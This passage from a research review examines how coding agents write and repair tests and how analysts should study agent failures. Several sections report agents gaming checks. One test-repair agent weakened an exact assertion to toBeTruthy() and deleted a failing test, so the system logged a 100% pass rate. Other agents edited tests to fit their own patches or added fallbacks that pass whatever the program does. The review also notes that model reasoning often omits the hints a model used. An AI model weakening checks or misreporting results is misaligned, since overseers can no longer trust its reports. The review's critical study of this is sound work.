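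Filippelli and colleagues suggest that a stronger model gets past mechanical problems and then fails on harder ones. In django-15629, OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini stopped at a missing module. With GPT-5-mini, its test ran but did not meet a requirement to use Django's migration system. This explanation is plausible, but the overall numbers barely support it. Requirement misunderstandings rose from 2.0% to 2.4% of OpenHands' tests, and from none to four tests for AssertFlip.

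SWT-Bench's scoring rule catches empty tests, because a test that always passes can't fail on the faulty code. But the taxonomy doesn't separate tests that passed on the faulty code from tests that failed on the fixed code. Knowing the size of each group would be useful, because tests in the first check too little, while tests in the second are broken or check the wrong thing.

### Passing tests that miss planted faults

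A valid reproduction test is only known to catch the reported bug. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many other faults agents' tests catch.

The Req2Test-Bench benchmark uses eight open-source projects whose developers describe behaviour in plain-language steps that state a starting condition (given), an event (when), and the expected result (then). The agent receives one such description, the declarations of the relevant functions, and the repository with the code for that behaviour removed. It must write test code for each step. The researchers then run the test on the complete program and its mutants. A test is *kill-complete* if it passes on the complete program and kills every mutant that the developers' own test kills.

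Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote passing tests most often. Averaged over the eight projects, its tests passed for 82.8% of the tasks but were kill-complete for only 33.8%.

This standard is strict because the developers' test kills 121 mutants on an average task, and a generated test fails if it misses even one of them. The average passing test from Codex with DeepSeek killed 91% of those mutants. But lowering the threshold to 95% raises the success rate only to 53.9%, so near misses explain less than half of the gap.

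A test can miss a mutant because it never runs the faulty line, or because it runs the line but doesn't detect the fault. In this configuration, 77.9% of the incomplete tests ran at least one faulty line and still passed.

With Codex, GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna but wrote kill-complete tests for only slightly more tasks (31.3% compared with 28.3%). The better configurations did better mostly because they passed more tasks. With DeepSeek, Codex and OpenHands wrote kill-complete tests about equally often on the tasks that both passed (51.5% and 54.4%).

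OpenHands passed much less often, though, because it delivered no test in 59.0% of its attempts, mostly because it used all 200 of its allowed model calls exploring the repository and never wrote a test file. The scaffold seems to be responsible. With the same model and call limit, and reasoning also switched off, Codex averaged about 97 calls and passed 57.6% of the tasks, compared with 32.7% for OpenHands.

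### The information gap

Qi and colleagues then examined 200 passing but incomplete tests, 40 from each of five configurations. They assigned labels using fixed rules and a judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and checked the labels by hand. In each configuration, 90% to 99% of the incomplete tests fell short where the requirement left something unstated, which they call the *information gap*.

More than half of the incomplete tests had an ambiguous setup, meaning that a test could create the required starting state in several ways. In one task from python-docx, a library for Word documents, the starting state was a document style. The developers' test loads the style from a sample file, but Codex with GPT-6 Sol wrote a test that built it directly in code. That test killed only 10 of the 110 mutants that the developers' test killed.

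The same contrast appears across python-docx. When the developers' test opened a sample file, 81.8% of agents' tests that also opened one were kill-complete, compared with 24.6% of those that built their own starting state.

For up to 28% of the incomplete tests, the requirement stated only part of the expected result. In 25 tasks from a toolkit for the Algorand blockchain, the requirement named a few fields of a response, but the developers' test compared the whole response. Only 9 of the 320 passing tests for these tasks were kill-complete, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote all 9.

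The 90% to 99% range partly follows from the method, so it is weaker evidence about causes than it seems. The researchers compared each test with the developers' test, and anything the developers' test covers beyond the wording of the requirement counts as unstated. Few requirements spell everything out, so most shortfalls would be put down to unstated details.

For 120 of the 200 tests, the agent could have found the missing information in its own workspace, for example in sample files or helper code. For most of the other 80, the information appeared only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed.

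### Unusual inputs and error handling

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what generated tests leave unchecked in a function. Four models each wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions using four strategies, producing 14,320 outputs. Most came from prompted models, not full agents. Unlike the agents in Req2Test-Bench, the models could read the code they were testing.

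Only 72.1% of the outputs were usable tests. Another 1,073 were placeholders whose only assertion was that true is true. All the placeholders came from Panta, a tool that generates and repairs tests in a loop and sometimes returns this fixed text instead of a test. They result from the tool's design, so they aren't evidence that a model was trying to cheat. But a placeholder can compile and pass, so anyone counting only passing tests would have counted it as a success.

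The usable tests mostly covered ordinary situations. For true-or-false parameters, they used each value more than 93% of the time. They used a missing value (`null`) in only 34.8% of the cases where one was possible, empty text or an empty list in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. The tests also rarely checked error handling. When the researchers emptied a `catch` block, the code that runs after an error, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time.

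The input figures are probably too low. The analysis couldn't determine 29.3% of the values that tests passed to the functions, and gave no credit for them. It also required a `null` test for every parameter whose type allows `null`, even if nothing in the program would pass one. Still, neither problem is likely to explain the whole difference between 93% and 24%.

The assertions were much better. When a test reached a return value that the researchers had changed, its assertions caught the change 84.2% of the time. They did worse on changed exception types (62.5%) and worst when the researchers replaced an object with one containing default values (32.5%). These tests mostly checked results reasonably well, but in too few situations.

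This seems to conflict with Req2Test-Bench, where most incomplete tests ran a faulty line without detecting the fault. The results probably differ because Shi and colleagues' models could read the expected result off the code. That makes precise assertions easy to write, but the assertions then record whatever the code currently does, including its bugs. Shi and colleagues treat the existing code as correct, so they count as wrong 623 outputs whose assertions disagreed with it. Some of those assertions could have matched the function's intended behavior.

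### Mocks

A *mock* is a stand-in for something the code depends on, such as a bank's payment service. The test sets the mock's replies and can then check how the code used it.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that asks a bank to authorise a payment. The function should retry after a timeout, make at most three attempts in total, and stop once the bank approves. In the test, the mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second. A faulty version of the function ignores the approval and makes a third call. The correct and faulty versions both report success, so an ordinary assertion passes on both. A *mock assertion*, which checks that the bank received exactly two calls, catches the fault.

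Ning and colleagues removed the mocks and mock assertions from 165 Java and Python test suites and had six models and three agents write new ones. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results show what changes when that model works inside an agent. In the table, "assertions matched" is the share of the original mock assertions that the new suites reproduced.

| | Java tests passing | Java assertions matched | Python tests passing | Python assertions matched |
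|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 44.1% | 61.2% | 86.5% | 71.8% |
| Claude Code | 71.2% | 59.8% | 79.2% | 46.5% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 88.7% | 54.0% | 96.0% | 36.6% |
| OpenCode | 83.1% | 45.7% | 82.8% | 42.8% |

On Java, the agents' tests passed far more often than tests from the model alone, but they reproduced slightly to moderately fewer of the assertions. On Python, they reproduced far fewer. Agents sometimes ran out of time and delivered nothing, which lowers their scores, but this can't explain most of the drop for mini-SWE-agent, since it had the highest Python pass rate and still matched the fewest assertions.

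Because a mock assertion can differ from the original and be just as good, Ning and colleagues also planted faults in how the code uses its dependencies. The agents were no better than the models alone at catching these faults. Giving the agents more time raised the pass rate somewhat but didn't bring their mocks any closer to the originals.

Mocks can also hide faults, because a mock returns the reply its author chose even if the real service would reply differently. Ning and colleagues cite an analysis by Hora and colleagues of more than 1.2 million GitHub commits, in which coding agents added mocks more often than human developers did. This is a reason to worry about over-mocking, but it doesn't show that the mocks were unnecessary. According to another study they cite, developers introduce 83% of tests with mocks because the real dependency is unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up.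 An agent in a sandbox without a database or network faces this problem more often than a developer does.

### Tests repaired by checking less

In the studies discussed so far, agents wrote new tests or filled in missing parts. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, describes a system that also repairs tests for a large business web application. When a test failed, an agent revised and reran it until it passed or the system reached its retry limit.

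Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports from the system, collected over 126 days and divided into ten groups of scenarios. In seven groups, the system ended with all remaining tests passing. Two of those seven results are misleading:

- In one group, the agent replaced `toBe(5)`, which requires a value of exactly 5, with `toBeTruthy()`, which also accepts 4, 6 and almost anything else.
- In another, the agent failed repeatedly to fix one of two test cases and then deleted it. The final report showed a pass rate of 100%.

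The agent repaired six of the seven groups, including these two, and the seventh needed no repair. Lee reports ordinary fixes in the other four, such as correcting how a test finds a button or how long it waits for a page. One of those four fixes also changed an assertion, but Lee doesn't count that change as weakening. The study shows that an agent can weaken or delete a check and have the system record a successful repair. It covers only one system and ten groups, with one person assigning the labels, so it can't show how common weakened tests are.

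### Does rewarding a pass lead to weaker tests?

A loop that stops when the tests pass rewards any change that makes them pass, and weakening an assertion is often easier than finding the right one. Lee's two cases fit this explanation well, as do the runs that Liu and colleagues labelled "validation retreat", in which agents edited a test to suit their patch. The mock results also fit, because Ning and colleagues' agents could run their tests and the experiment saved an agent's work only once every test passed.

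The Req2Test-Bench results are harder to explain this way. Its agents could run commands, but the code they were testing had been replaced by placeholders that always raised an error. No test of the required behaviour passed during the run, so feedback can't have made their tests weaker. Yet about 10% of the incomplete tests by Codex with DeepSeek contained fallbacks that let a step pass whatever the program did. The agents had been told that their tests would later run on the complete program, so they may have added the fallbacks to keep the tests from failing there. Training that rewards passing tests could have the same effect, but this experiment can't detect that.

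Feedback can also make tests stronger. In one of Shi and colleagues' strategies, the model plans and writes a test, then revises it once based on which mutants survived. Compared with planning alone, this raised GPT-5.4's coverage of negative inputs from 43% to 62% and of empty inputs from 40% to 55%. It hardly helped with `catch` blocks, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 11% to 13%. The share of unusable outputs across all four models also rose, from 21.5% to 26.6%.

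AssertFlip supports the same conclusion. It also uses a passing run, but only as a first step towards a test that should fail on the faulty code, which an always-true assertion could never do.

Rewarding a pass is a good explanation for weak tests in runs where the record shows that the agent wrote a strict check, saw it fail and replaced it. It doesn't explain weak tests in general. Many seem to arise because agents take the shortest route to a starting state or models try only typical inputs, and both happen without any feedback. The mock study comes closest to isolating the effect of rewarding a pass because it compares agents with the same model working alone, but the agents also had different tools, instructions and time limits.

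### Is the developers' test a fair standard?

Req2Test-Bench uses the developers' test as the standard for an adequate test. If the requirement is vague, an agent can test everything stated in it and still fall short of that standard. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete test may be valid under a narrower reading of the requirement.

Their results suggest that this matters a lot. For Codex with DeepSeek, the gap between passing tests and kill-complete tests is 49 percentage points. When they count only mutants in the removed code, which implements the required behaviour, the gap is 11.9 points. The gap persists, as they point out, but it is about three quarters smaller. Many of the missed faults must have been in other code that the developers' test also exercised. In the python-docx example, the requirement was about a style, and a test that builds the style directly cannot catch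 a fault in the code that opens files.

Another analysis of theirs, less favourable to the agents, counts only the mutants that the developers' test kills through its final checks and excludes those that would have made it fail without them. This shrinks the gap by only 24% to 37% across seven of the configurations, so the agents' tests were also missing checks that the developers considered worth writing.

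It seems fair to expect an agent to use information in its workspace. A new developer on the project would probably notice the sample files and use them. It is less fair to expect an agent to follow a convention that appears only in tests the benchmark has removed, because in a real repository the agent could read the neighbouring tests. The unmentioned function name in pylint-4551 is the same kind of problem.

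The standard is also lenient because it counts only mutants that the developers' test kills, so catching faults that the developers missed doesn't affect an agent's score. Shi and colleagues note that human-written tests also favour normal inputs. A kill-complete test could therefore omit `null` and negative numbers.

The mock study has a different bias because its standard is more thorough than ordinary practice. Ning and colleagues wrote the Python test suites themselves and added checks to 53 of the 59 Java ones, so a test as good as a typical developer's could score badly.

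A fairer comparison would give the requirement and the same workspace to several developers who hadn't seen the original test, and count the mutants their tests kill. If the developers also missed a mutant, the requirement would be the more likely cause. Qi and colleagues ran a related experiment on 17 of the Algorand tasks, in which one of them rewrote the requirement to say what the original test checks, without naming any code. Codex with GPT-6 Luna then wrote 14 kill-complete tests, up from 2, so on most of those tasks the agent could write the stronger test once the requirement specified what to check.

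## Studying a single case in depth

Many of the explanations in the last two sections come from close readings of single runs. Readers tend to remember these runs long after they have forgotten the percentages. How much a single run can show depends on the claim and on why the researcher chose that run.

### What one case can establish

One case can show that something happens, as Lee's did when an agent deleted a failing test and the system reported a 100% pass rate. It can also refute a universal claim or suggest the steps by which one event led to another. It can't show how often something happens, however carefully a researcher studies it.

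A counterexample can refute only a claim that allows no exceptions, such as the claim that a small fix is always easy. Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that their 12 small but unsolved tasks also invalidate earlier work linking patch size to difficulty. But that link is a correlation, which can hold despite exceptions, and it appears in their own data too (−0.38).

Robert Yin, whose textbook *Case Study Research* first appeared in 1984, separates statistical generalisation, which goes from a sample to a population, from analytic generalisation, which goes from a case to a theory that researchers then test on further cases. Runeson and Höst adapt this tradition to software engineering in their guidelines. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence and keeping a chain of evidence, so that a reader can trace each conclusion back to the record. Yin also expects a case study to examine its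 subject in its real-world context. A benchmark run has little of this context, since no maintainer answers questions or reviews the patch, so most "case studies" of coding agents fit the term only loosely.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that a well-chosen case can support a general claim. His example is that a piece of metal and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum. If the rule holds for two such different materials, it probably holds for most others. He calls this a critical case. For coding agents, the equivalent would be a task with a clear issue, a small fix and a familiar project. An agent that fails under such favourable conditions will probably fail for the same reason in harder ones.

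Flyvbjerg also reports objections to single-case studies. The psychologist Donald Campbell once wrote that they have almost no scientific value because they lack any control, though he later became one of their strongest defenders. The sociologist Anthony Giddens held that they generalise only when there are enough of them to judge what is typical. Flyvbjerg replies that whether a single case generalises depends on the case and how the researcher chose it.

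Campbell's objection is easier to answer for agents than for people, because a researcher can restore the repository and run the same agent again. Giddens's objection is harder to dismiss, because Flyvbjerg's physics example depends on a claim that covers every falling object, while most claims about agents describe tendencies.

### Four kinds of case

| Kind | How it relates to other cases | What it is good for | Example |
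|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Close to a common pattern | Showing how an ordinary failure unfolds | astropy-14182, a partial fix |
| Extreme | At the far end of some scale | Making a mechanism easy to see | sphinx-11510, where GPT-5 copied over 100 lines to add one event |
| Deviant | Contradicts an expected pattern | Finding out what the expectation leaves out | matplotlib-23476, a three-line fix that 19 agents missed |
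| Paired | Alike in most respects, with different outcomes | Narrowing down what made the difference | Two patches for matplotlib-25311 |

An analyst can call a case typical only after counting, which is why typical cases belong after a taxonomy rather than before it.

Comparing two runs is more informative when the runs have more in common. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two 32-step runs on astropy-13579. The CodeSweep agent, using the Kimi K2 model, read the code first, made several failed edits and eventually passed. SWE-agent with GPT-4 started editing at the first step and never got out of a cycle of edits and errors. Reading the code first may have made the difference, but the runs also used different models and scaffolds.

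*$V_1$* (2026), a paper about choosing among parallel attempts at a problem, contains a closer pair of candidate patches. In matplotlib-25311, saving a chart with a draggable legend crashes, and the issue mentions that draggable annotations cause the same error. The patch that changed the parent class shared by legends and annotations passed, while the one that changed only the legend code failed.

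According to the paper, the failing patch missed annotations. That is a plausible explanation, but the example code in the issue has only a legend, so a legend-only patch could have fixed the reported crash. Finding out why the patch failed would require reading the tests. The passing patch may also be flawed. As printed, it disconnects the dragging controls on the open chart before copying the chart, so the legend may no longer move after a user saves it.

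### A worked case: matplotlib-23476

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, called figures. Each figure has a resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On a high-resolution screen, such as a recent Mac's, Matplotlib doubles this number and stores the original separately. The bug appears when a user saves a figure with `pickle`, Python's tool for writing objects to a file. Matplotlib saves the doubled number, then doubles it again when the user reloads the figure. A figure at 200 DPI goes to 400, then 800, and so on.

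The developers fixed the bug with three lines that reset the DPI to its stored original value just before saving. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the best agent took 61 steps. It found the file with the saving code and worked out that the DPI was doubling, but then edited four other files that handle display. They conclude that the agent fixed the wrong layer of the program. It tried to stop the DPI from changing, when it only had to keep the changed value out of the saved file.

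Checking this conclusion requires the same evidence that Jiang and colleagues used to diagnose failures: the issue, the repository before the fix, both patches, the hidden tests and the trajectory.

The doubling is not itself a mistake, because the documentation for Matplotlib's *_set_device_pixel_ratio(self, ratio)*, the internal method that adjusts a figure to its screen, describes the change in DPI as intended. An agent that removed the doubling would therefore break something that works.

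The developers' test creates a figure at 42 DPI, sets a pixel ratio of 7 and checks that the DPI is 294. It then saves and reloads the figure and checks that the DPI is 42. The test seems fair because it doesn't depend on where the fix is made. Code that restored the original DPI on loading would also pass. The test for django-11790 is much narrower. Claude's patch stored a form field's maximum length as text instead of a number, and it failed the test even though the resulting web page was identical.

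Running the agent's patch against the Matplotlib test would also narrow down the mistake. If the agent had removed the scaling, the check for 294 would fail. If it had only stopped Matplotlib from scaling a figure twice, that check would pass and the check for 42 would fail.

The trajectory matters most for checking whether the agent ever reproduced the bug, which Mehtiyev and Assunção don't discuss. The benchmark runs its tasks in Linux containers, which have no Mac screen, so the agent could reproduce the bug only by setting the pixel ratio itself, as the test does. If it never did so, it was editing display code without being able to see the problem. One of the four files, `_macosx.m`, contains Mac-only code that the agent could not have compiled in those containers.

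| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudged which layer to fix | It found the saving code but edited display code | Show it a working reproduction and see whether it still edits the display code |
| The test is too narrow | The test checks the DPI, not the location of the fix | Write a correct fix elsewhere and run the test |
| The issue leaves out a requirement | The documentation describes the scaling as intended | Have developers fix the bug from the issue and the code alone |
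| The agent couldn't reproduce the bug | The container has no Mac screen | Look for a reproduction in the trajectory |
| Bad luck | Each agent ran once | Run the same agent 20 times |

Bad luck is hard to rule out, even after 19 failures in 19 attempts. If every agent had the same chance of success, that result would be compatible with a chance of up to about 15%.

The wrong-layer reading probably describes this agent's patch accurately. It is less convincing as an explanation, because an agent that couldn't see the bug might have edited the same four files. The remedy would be better judgement about program structure under the first explanation and a way to simulate the screen under the second. The account also covers only one of 19 agents, and the others may have failed differently.

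### The other eleven tasks

Mehtiyev and Assunção describe all 12 of their small, unsolved tasks as easy by human judgement, though the benchmark's annotators estimated that only four would take under 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour. For each task, they compared the patch from a top-performing agent with the reference patch. The agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10.

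They attribute 10 of the failures to poor architectural judgement. In the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix or used the wrong commands for TeX, a typesetting language.

The group of 10 is mixed. In six, the agent clearly worked on a different part of the program than the developers did, for example the code that calls a function instead of the function itself. In sympy-21930, the agent's patch was too broad because it changed general code as well as the specific case. django-16667 is labeled "wrong control flow", which sounds like an ordinary logic error.

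Comparing a failed patch with the reference patch can also mislead. The two always differ somehow, and an analyst who treats the reference patch as the standard can usually say that the agent made its fix at the wrong level or with the wrong scope. The same difference would appear if the agent had written a reasonable fix and the tests had required something that the issue never mentioned.

At least one of the 10 may be such a case. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed, and judged 14 of them invalid by a deliberately strict standard. In one, the issue describes a problem with negative hours, but the tests also cover negative minutes. That description matches django-10999, which concerns how Django reads negative durations. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe that failure as applying the issue's suggested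 fix where the developers redesigned the code. They count it as poor architectural judgement, whereas Brand and Denain would blame the task. The test would probably be fair by Aggarwal and Hu's criteria, since negative minutes are so close to negative hours.

About four of the 12 tasks would be invalid at the rate in Brand and Denain's sample of 40, and about seven at the rate in OpenAI's audit of difficult tasks. Neither sample was drawn from these 12, so the figures are only a reason to check that each task is valid before explaining why agents failed it.

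Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 unsolved tasks with 25 equally small tasks that every agent solved. Of 90 features, five differed at the usual 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce. One difference is probably real, though. The unsolved tasks averaged 2.4 FAIL_TO_PASS tests and the solved ones 1.2 (p < 0.001). More tests could mean more unstated requirements or more chances to catch a superficial fix, so the difference doesn't show which of the two readings is right.

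The differences in testing were no longer significant when Mehtiyev and Assunção considered only patches of up to five lines. But only six of the 12 tasks have patches that small, so a real difference could easily go undetected.

A better check would be to give each issue and repository to several developers who haven't seen the fix. If their patches pass, the tests are fair and the agents are at fault. It would also help to read the 25 solved tasks in the same way as the unsolved ones. If many of the solved tasks also required a choice between layers, that choice alone doesn't make a task unsolvable.

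### Newer models have solved at least one

"Never solved" means that none of 19 particular agents solved the task. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of the benchmark, all but 15 tasks. Its results by difficulty imply that four of those 15 are rated at more than an hour and the other 11 at an hour or less. Mehtiyev and Assunção's 12 small tasks are all rated at an hour or less, so Opus 5 must have solved at least one of them.

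It must also have solved at least 40 of the 55 tasks that all 19 agents failed. If the small tasks are typical of the 55, it probably solved about nine of the small ones.

Vals AI publishes totals for each difficulty level rather than results for each task, so matplotlib-23476 could still be among the failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* provides task-level results for 134 systems, so researchers could look up each of the 12.

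Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that larger models and more training on code may not close the gap, and that agents may need explicit mechanisms for reasoning about the boundaries between components. The Opus 5 result is some evidence against this, because Vals AI used a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. But the fixes have been public for years, and a model could easily reproduce a two- or three-line patch from its training data. A similar bug in new or private code would be a better test.

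### Common faults in published cases

Authors naturally pick vivid examples. Mehtiyev and Assunção present matplotlib-23476 as a representative case. The agent didn't edit the right file, which makes the wrong-layer idea easy to show in a diagram, but this apparently happened in only two tasks. In the other ten, the agent edited the file that the developers changed and still failed.

Hindsight bias is harder to notice. The issue describes a resolution that doubles on a Mac, so Mac display code is a sensible place to start looking. Yet anyone who has read the three-line fix will find it strange that an agent edited four display files. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Analysts are in the same position when they read the reference patch first.

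The third fault is treating an agent's written reasoning as the actual reason for its actions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only 25% of the time on average.

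Written reasoning is still useful evidence. It can show what information the agent had, and the agent's later steps often depend on what it wrote, whether or not that was an accurate report at the time. The reasoning is most convincing when it fits the agent's actions. In the scikit-learn-13135 run, GPT-5 wrote that the error persisted even after it had sorted the cluster centres, and this false belief explains its change of plan well.

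Claims about motive need much more evidence. Jiang and colleagues attribute Gemini's use of the suggestion in scikit-learn-26194 to sycophancy, a tendency to favour what the user seems to want, but Gemini may have judged the suggestion to be correct. Rerunning the task without the suggestion would show whether it influenced the patch, but not whether sycophancy was the reason.

### A short protocol

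These steps won't remove every bias, but they make the common faults easier to catch.

1. Before reading the trajectory, write down why you chose the case, which pool it came from and how many other cases you considered.
2. Read the issue and the original code before the reference patch. Write down which fixes you would accept.
3. Read the hidden tests, run the agent's patch and record exactly which check fails.
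4. List at least one explanation that doesn't blame the agent's judgement, such as an unfair test or a bug it couldn't reproduce. For each explanation, note what the record should contain if it is true.
5. Keep the agent's actions, its written reasoning and your own inferences in separate columns. "Edited four display files" is an action, while "misunderstood the architecture" is an inference.
6. Run the same agent on the task several more times, and report the runs that don't fit your account.
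7. Have a second person assess the case without seeing your conclusion, and publish the trajectory, both patches and the test output.

For a case like matplotlib-23476, the first four steps might take an afternoon. Repeated runs take more resources, but a researcher who can't do them can still publish the case as an example of what one agent did in a single run.

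## Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A case study can suggest that some behaviour leads to failure. To check whether the behaviour is more common in failed runs, researchers have to compare many failed and successful runs, and the answer can depend on which runs they compare.

### Are failed runs longer?

Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs took 12.6% to 82.5% more steps than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. They suggested that stopping runs early could save computation. Mehtiyev and Assunção first confirmed the pattern in their 9,374 trajectories, where each of the 19 agents took 14% to 112% more steps when it failed than when it succeeded.

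Comparing runs on the same task reversed the result. On the 416 contested tasks, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

A small invented example shows how both results can come from the same data.

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 22 steps, solved | 44 steps, solved | 66 steps, failed |
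| Weak agent | 18 steps, solved | 40 steps, failed | 58 steps, failed |

Failed runs are longer for both agents. The strong agent averages 33 steps when it succeeds and takes 66 when it fails, while the weak agent takes 18 when it succeeds and averages 49 when it fails. But on the medium task, the only one that one agent solves and the other fails, the successful run is slightly longer, at 44 steps to 40. Harder tasks take more steps and the strong agent is a little more thorough, which is enough to explain both results even if failing has no effect on length.

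Comparing an agent's failed runs with its own successful ones keeps the model, scaffold and settings the same, but the failures are mostly on harder tasks. Task difficulty also affects run length, and all 19 agents took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved. Comparing different agents' runs on the same task removes the difference in difficulty, but most of the successes then come from strong agents and most of the failures from weak ones. Any difference in working habits between strong and weak agents therefore looks like a difference between success and failure. Changing a single setting can also make runs much longer. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared GPT-5.5 at medium and extra-high reasoning effort in the same scaffold, the average number of actions rose from 24.2 to 43.4.

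One can adjust for both the task and the agent. In the example, the two agents have the same outcome on the easy and hard tasks, where the strong agent takes 4 and 8 more steps, or 6 on average. On the medium task it takes only 4 more, so the weak agent's failed run is about 2 steps longer than expected. That is far less than the gaps of 33 and 31 steps within each agent, and without the adjustment the failed run is 4 steps shorter than the successful run on the same task. The adjustment assumes that the strong agent is equally thorough on every task, which may not be true. Repeated runs of one agent on one task would avoid this assumption, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task.

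Newer studies have the same difficulty. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks. For a given model and scaffold, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. They describe a failing run as one that kept going instead of giving up. But this compares each agent's runs on different tasks, so the failed runs may be longer because their tasks were harder.

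Failed runs can also be longer simply because success ends a run. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) studied 40 runs each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 iterations. Its successful runs averaged 22 iterations and its failed runs averaged 40. AutoCodeRover stops after applying a patch, without testing it, and its successful and failed runs had similar average lengths.

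Length can still help predict failure, since someone monitoring a single agent doesn't need to know why its long runs fail more often. The signal is weak, though. Mehtiyev and Assunção's effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen successful run by the same agent about 59% to 78% of the time, depending on the agent. A strict length limit would also stop some runs that would have succeeded. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, the longest successful OpenHands run on SWE-bench Verified had 295 steps and the longest failed run had 297.

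### Habits of successful agents

Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that three patterns in how agents use their steps correlate with the resolve rate across the 19 agents.

| Habit | Correlation with resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first 10 steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on validation | +0.50 |

These correlations compare agents with other agents, not failed runs with successful ones, and the agents differ greatly in strength. SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus starts editing immediately and solves 15% of the tasks. One agent with Claude Opus 4.5 makes its first edit at step 9.4 on average, and both agents that use this model solve about 79%. Reading first may help, but Opus 4.5 is also a much newer model that writes better code, which alone could explain its higher score.

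The agents' consistency makes the two explanations harder to separate. Whatever the size of the fix, Claude 3 Opus edits immediately and strong agents spend 35% to 37% of their steps on validation. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that each agent applies a fixed strategy. If so, each of the 19 strategies in their data is tied to a single agent, and the data can't show whether the strategy or something else about the agent made the difference.

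This also weakens their suggestion that a monitoring system could flag runs with early edits. It would flag almost every run by Claude 3 Opus and few by Opus 4.5. The flags would show which agent is weaker, which its owner presumably already knows, but wouldn't help predict which of that agent's runs will fail.

Nineteen agents are also a small sample. The 95% interval for the validation correlation runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.8, and 12 of the agents use one of just two scaffolds. One exception to the correlation is the scaffold Trae with the model Doubao, which spends only 0.1% of its steps on validation but solves 78.5% of the tasks.

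Dan and colleagues studied testing by comparing runs by the same model, which removes differences in model strength. After adjusting for scaffold, programming language and run length, they found that running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success for each of their three models. An agent that solves 90% of tasks without such a test has odds of 9 to 1, and doubling them would raise its success rate to about 95%.

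This is better evidence that testing helps, but the adjustment doesn't fully account for task difficulty. Causation could also be reversed, since an agent that struggles to find a fix may run out of time while still editing, before it can test anything. To settle the question, researchers would have to make the same agent test more or less and see whether its success rate changes.

### Ninety comparisons at once

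Researchers who don't know which features matter often test many. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared small unsolved and solved tasks on 90 features, and five had a p-value below 0.05.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Even if none of the 90 features mattered, we would expect about 4.5 of them to have p-values below 0.05 by chance (90 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 99%.

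| Feature | Unsolved tasks | Solved tasks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of FAIL_TO_PASS tests | 2.42 | 1.24 | < 0.001 |
| Test files with FAIL_TO_PASS tests | 2.17 | 1.20 | 0.001 |
| Files in the developers' test patch | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Issue includes code that reproduces the bug | 67% | 24% | 0.014 |
| Changes in the developers' test patch | 21.25 | 12.64 | 0.025 |

Finding five results below 0.05 is therefore no evidence that any of the features matter. The sizes of the p-values are more informative, because 90 tests would produce, on average, only about 0.09 p-values of 0.001 or less by chance alone.

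The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 0.05 by the number of statistical tests. This keeps the chance of any false positives below 5%. Here the threshold is 0.00056. Only the result for the number of FAIL_TO_PASS tests might meet it, but the paper gives that p-value only as "< 0.001", which is too imprecise to tell.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers accept. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

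p-value number *k* ≤ (*k* / number of tests) × 0.05

They accept that result and every result before it. The second threshold is 2/90 × 0.05 = 0.0011, so the second feature just passes, allowing for rounding. The third threshold is 0.0017, so the third feature fails because its p-value is 0.003. The two features after it also fail. The two that pass measure nearly the same thing, so they amount to a single finding that the unsolved tasks have more tests to satisfy.

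The result about reproduction code shows why researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons. Unsolved tasks include such code more often, but among 90 features, chance alone would be expected to produce a p-value this small. The difference may therefore not need an explanation, even though a plausible one is easy to find: the code might draw the agent's attention to the symptom instead of the cause.

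Strict corrections for multiple comparisons also hide real differences. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared all 435 pairs of the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. It found a difference at the 5% level in 194 pairs, when chance alone would produce about 22. Only 41 remained significant after the Holm correction, which is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni. Most of the 194 differences are probably real, but the data can't show which ones.

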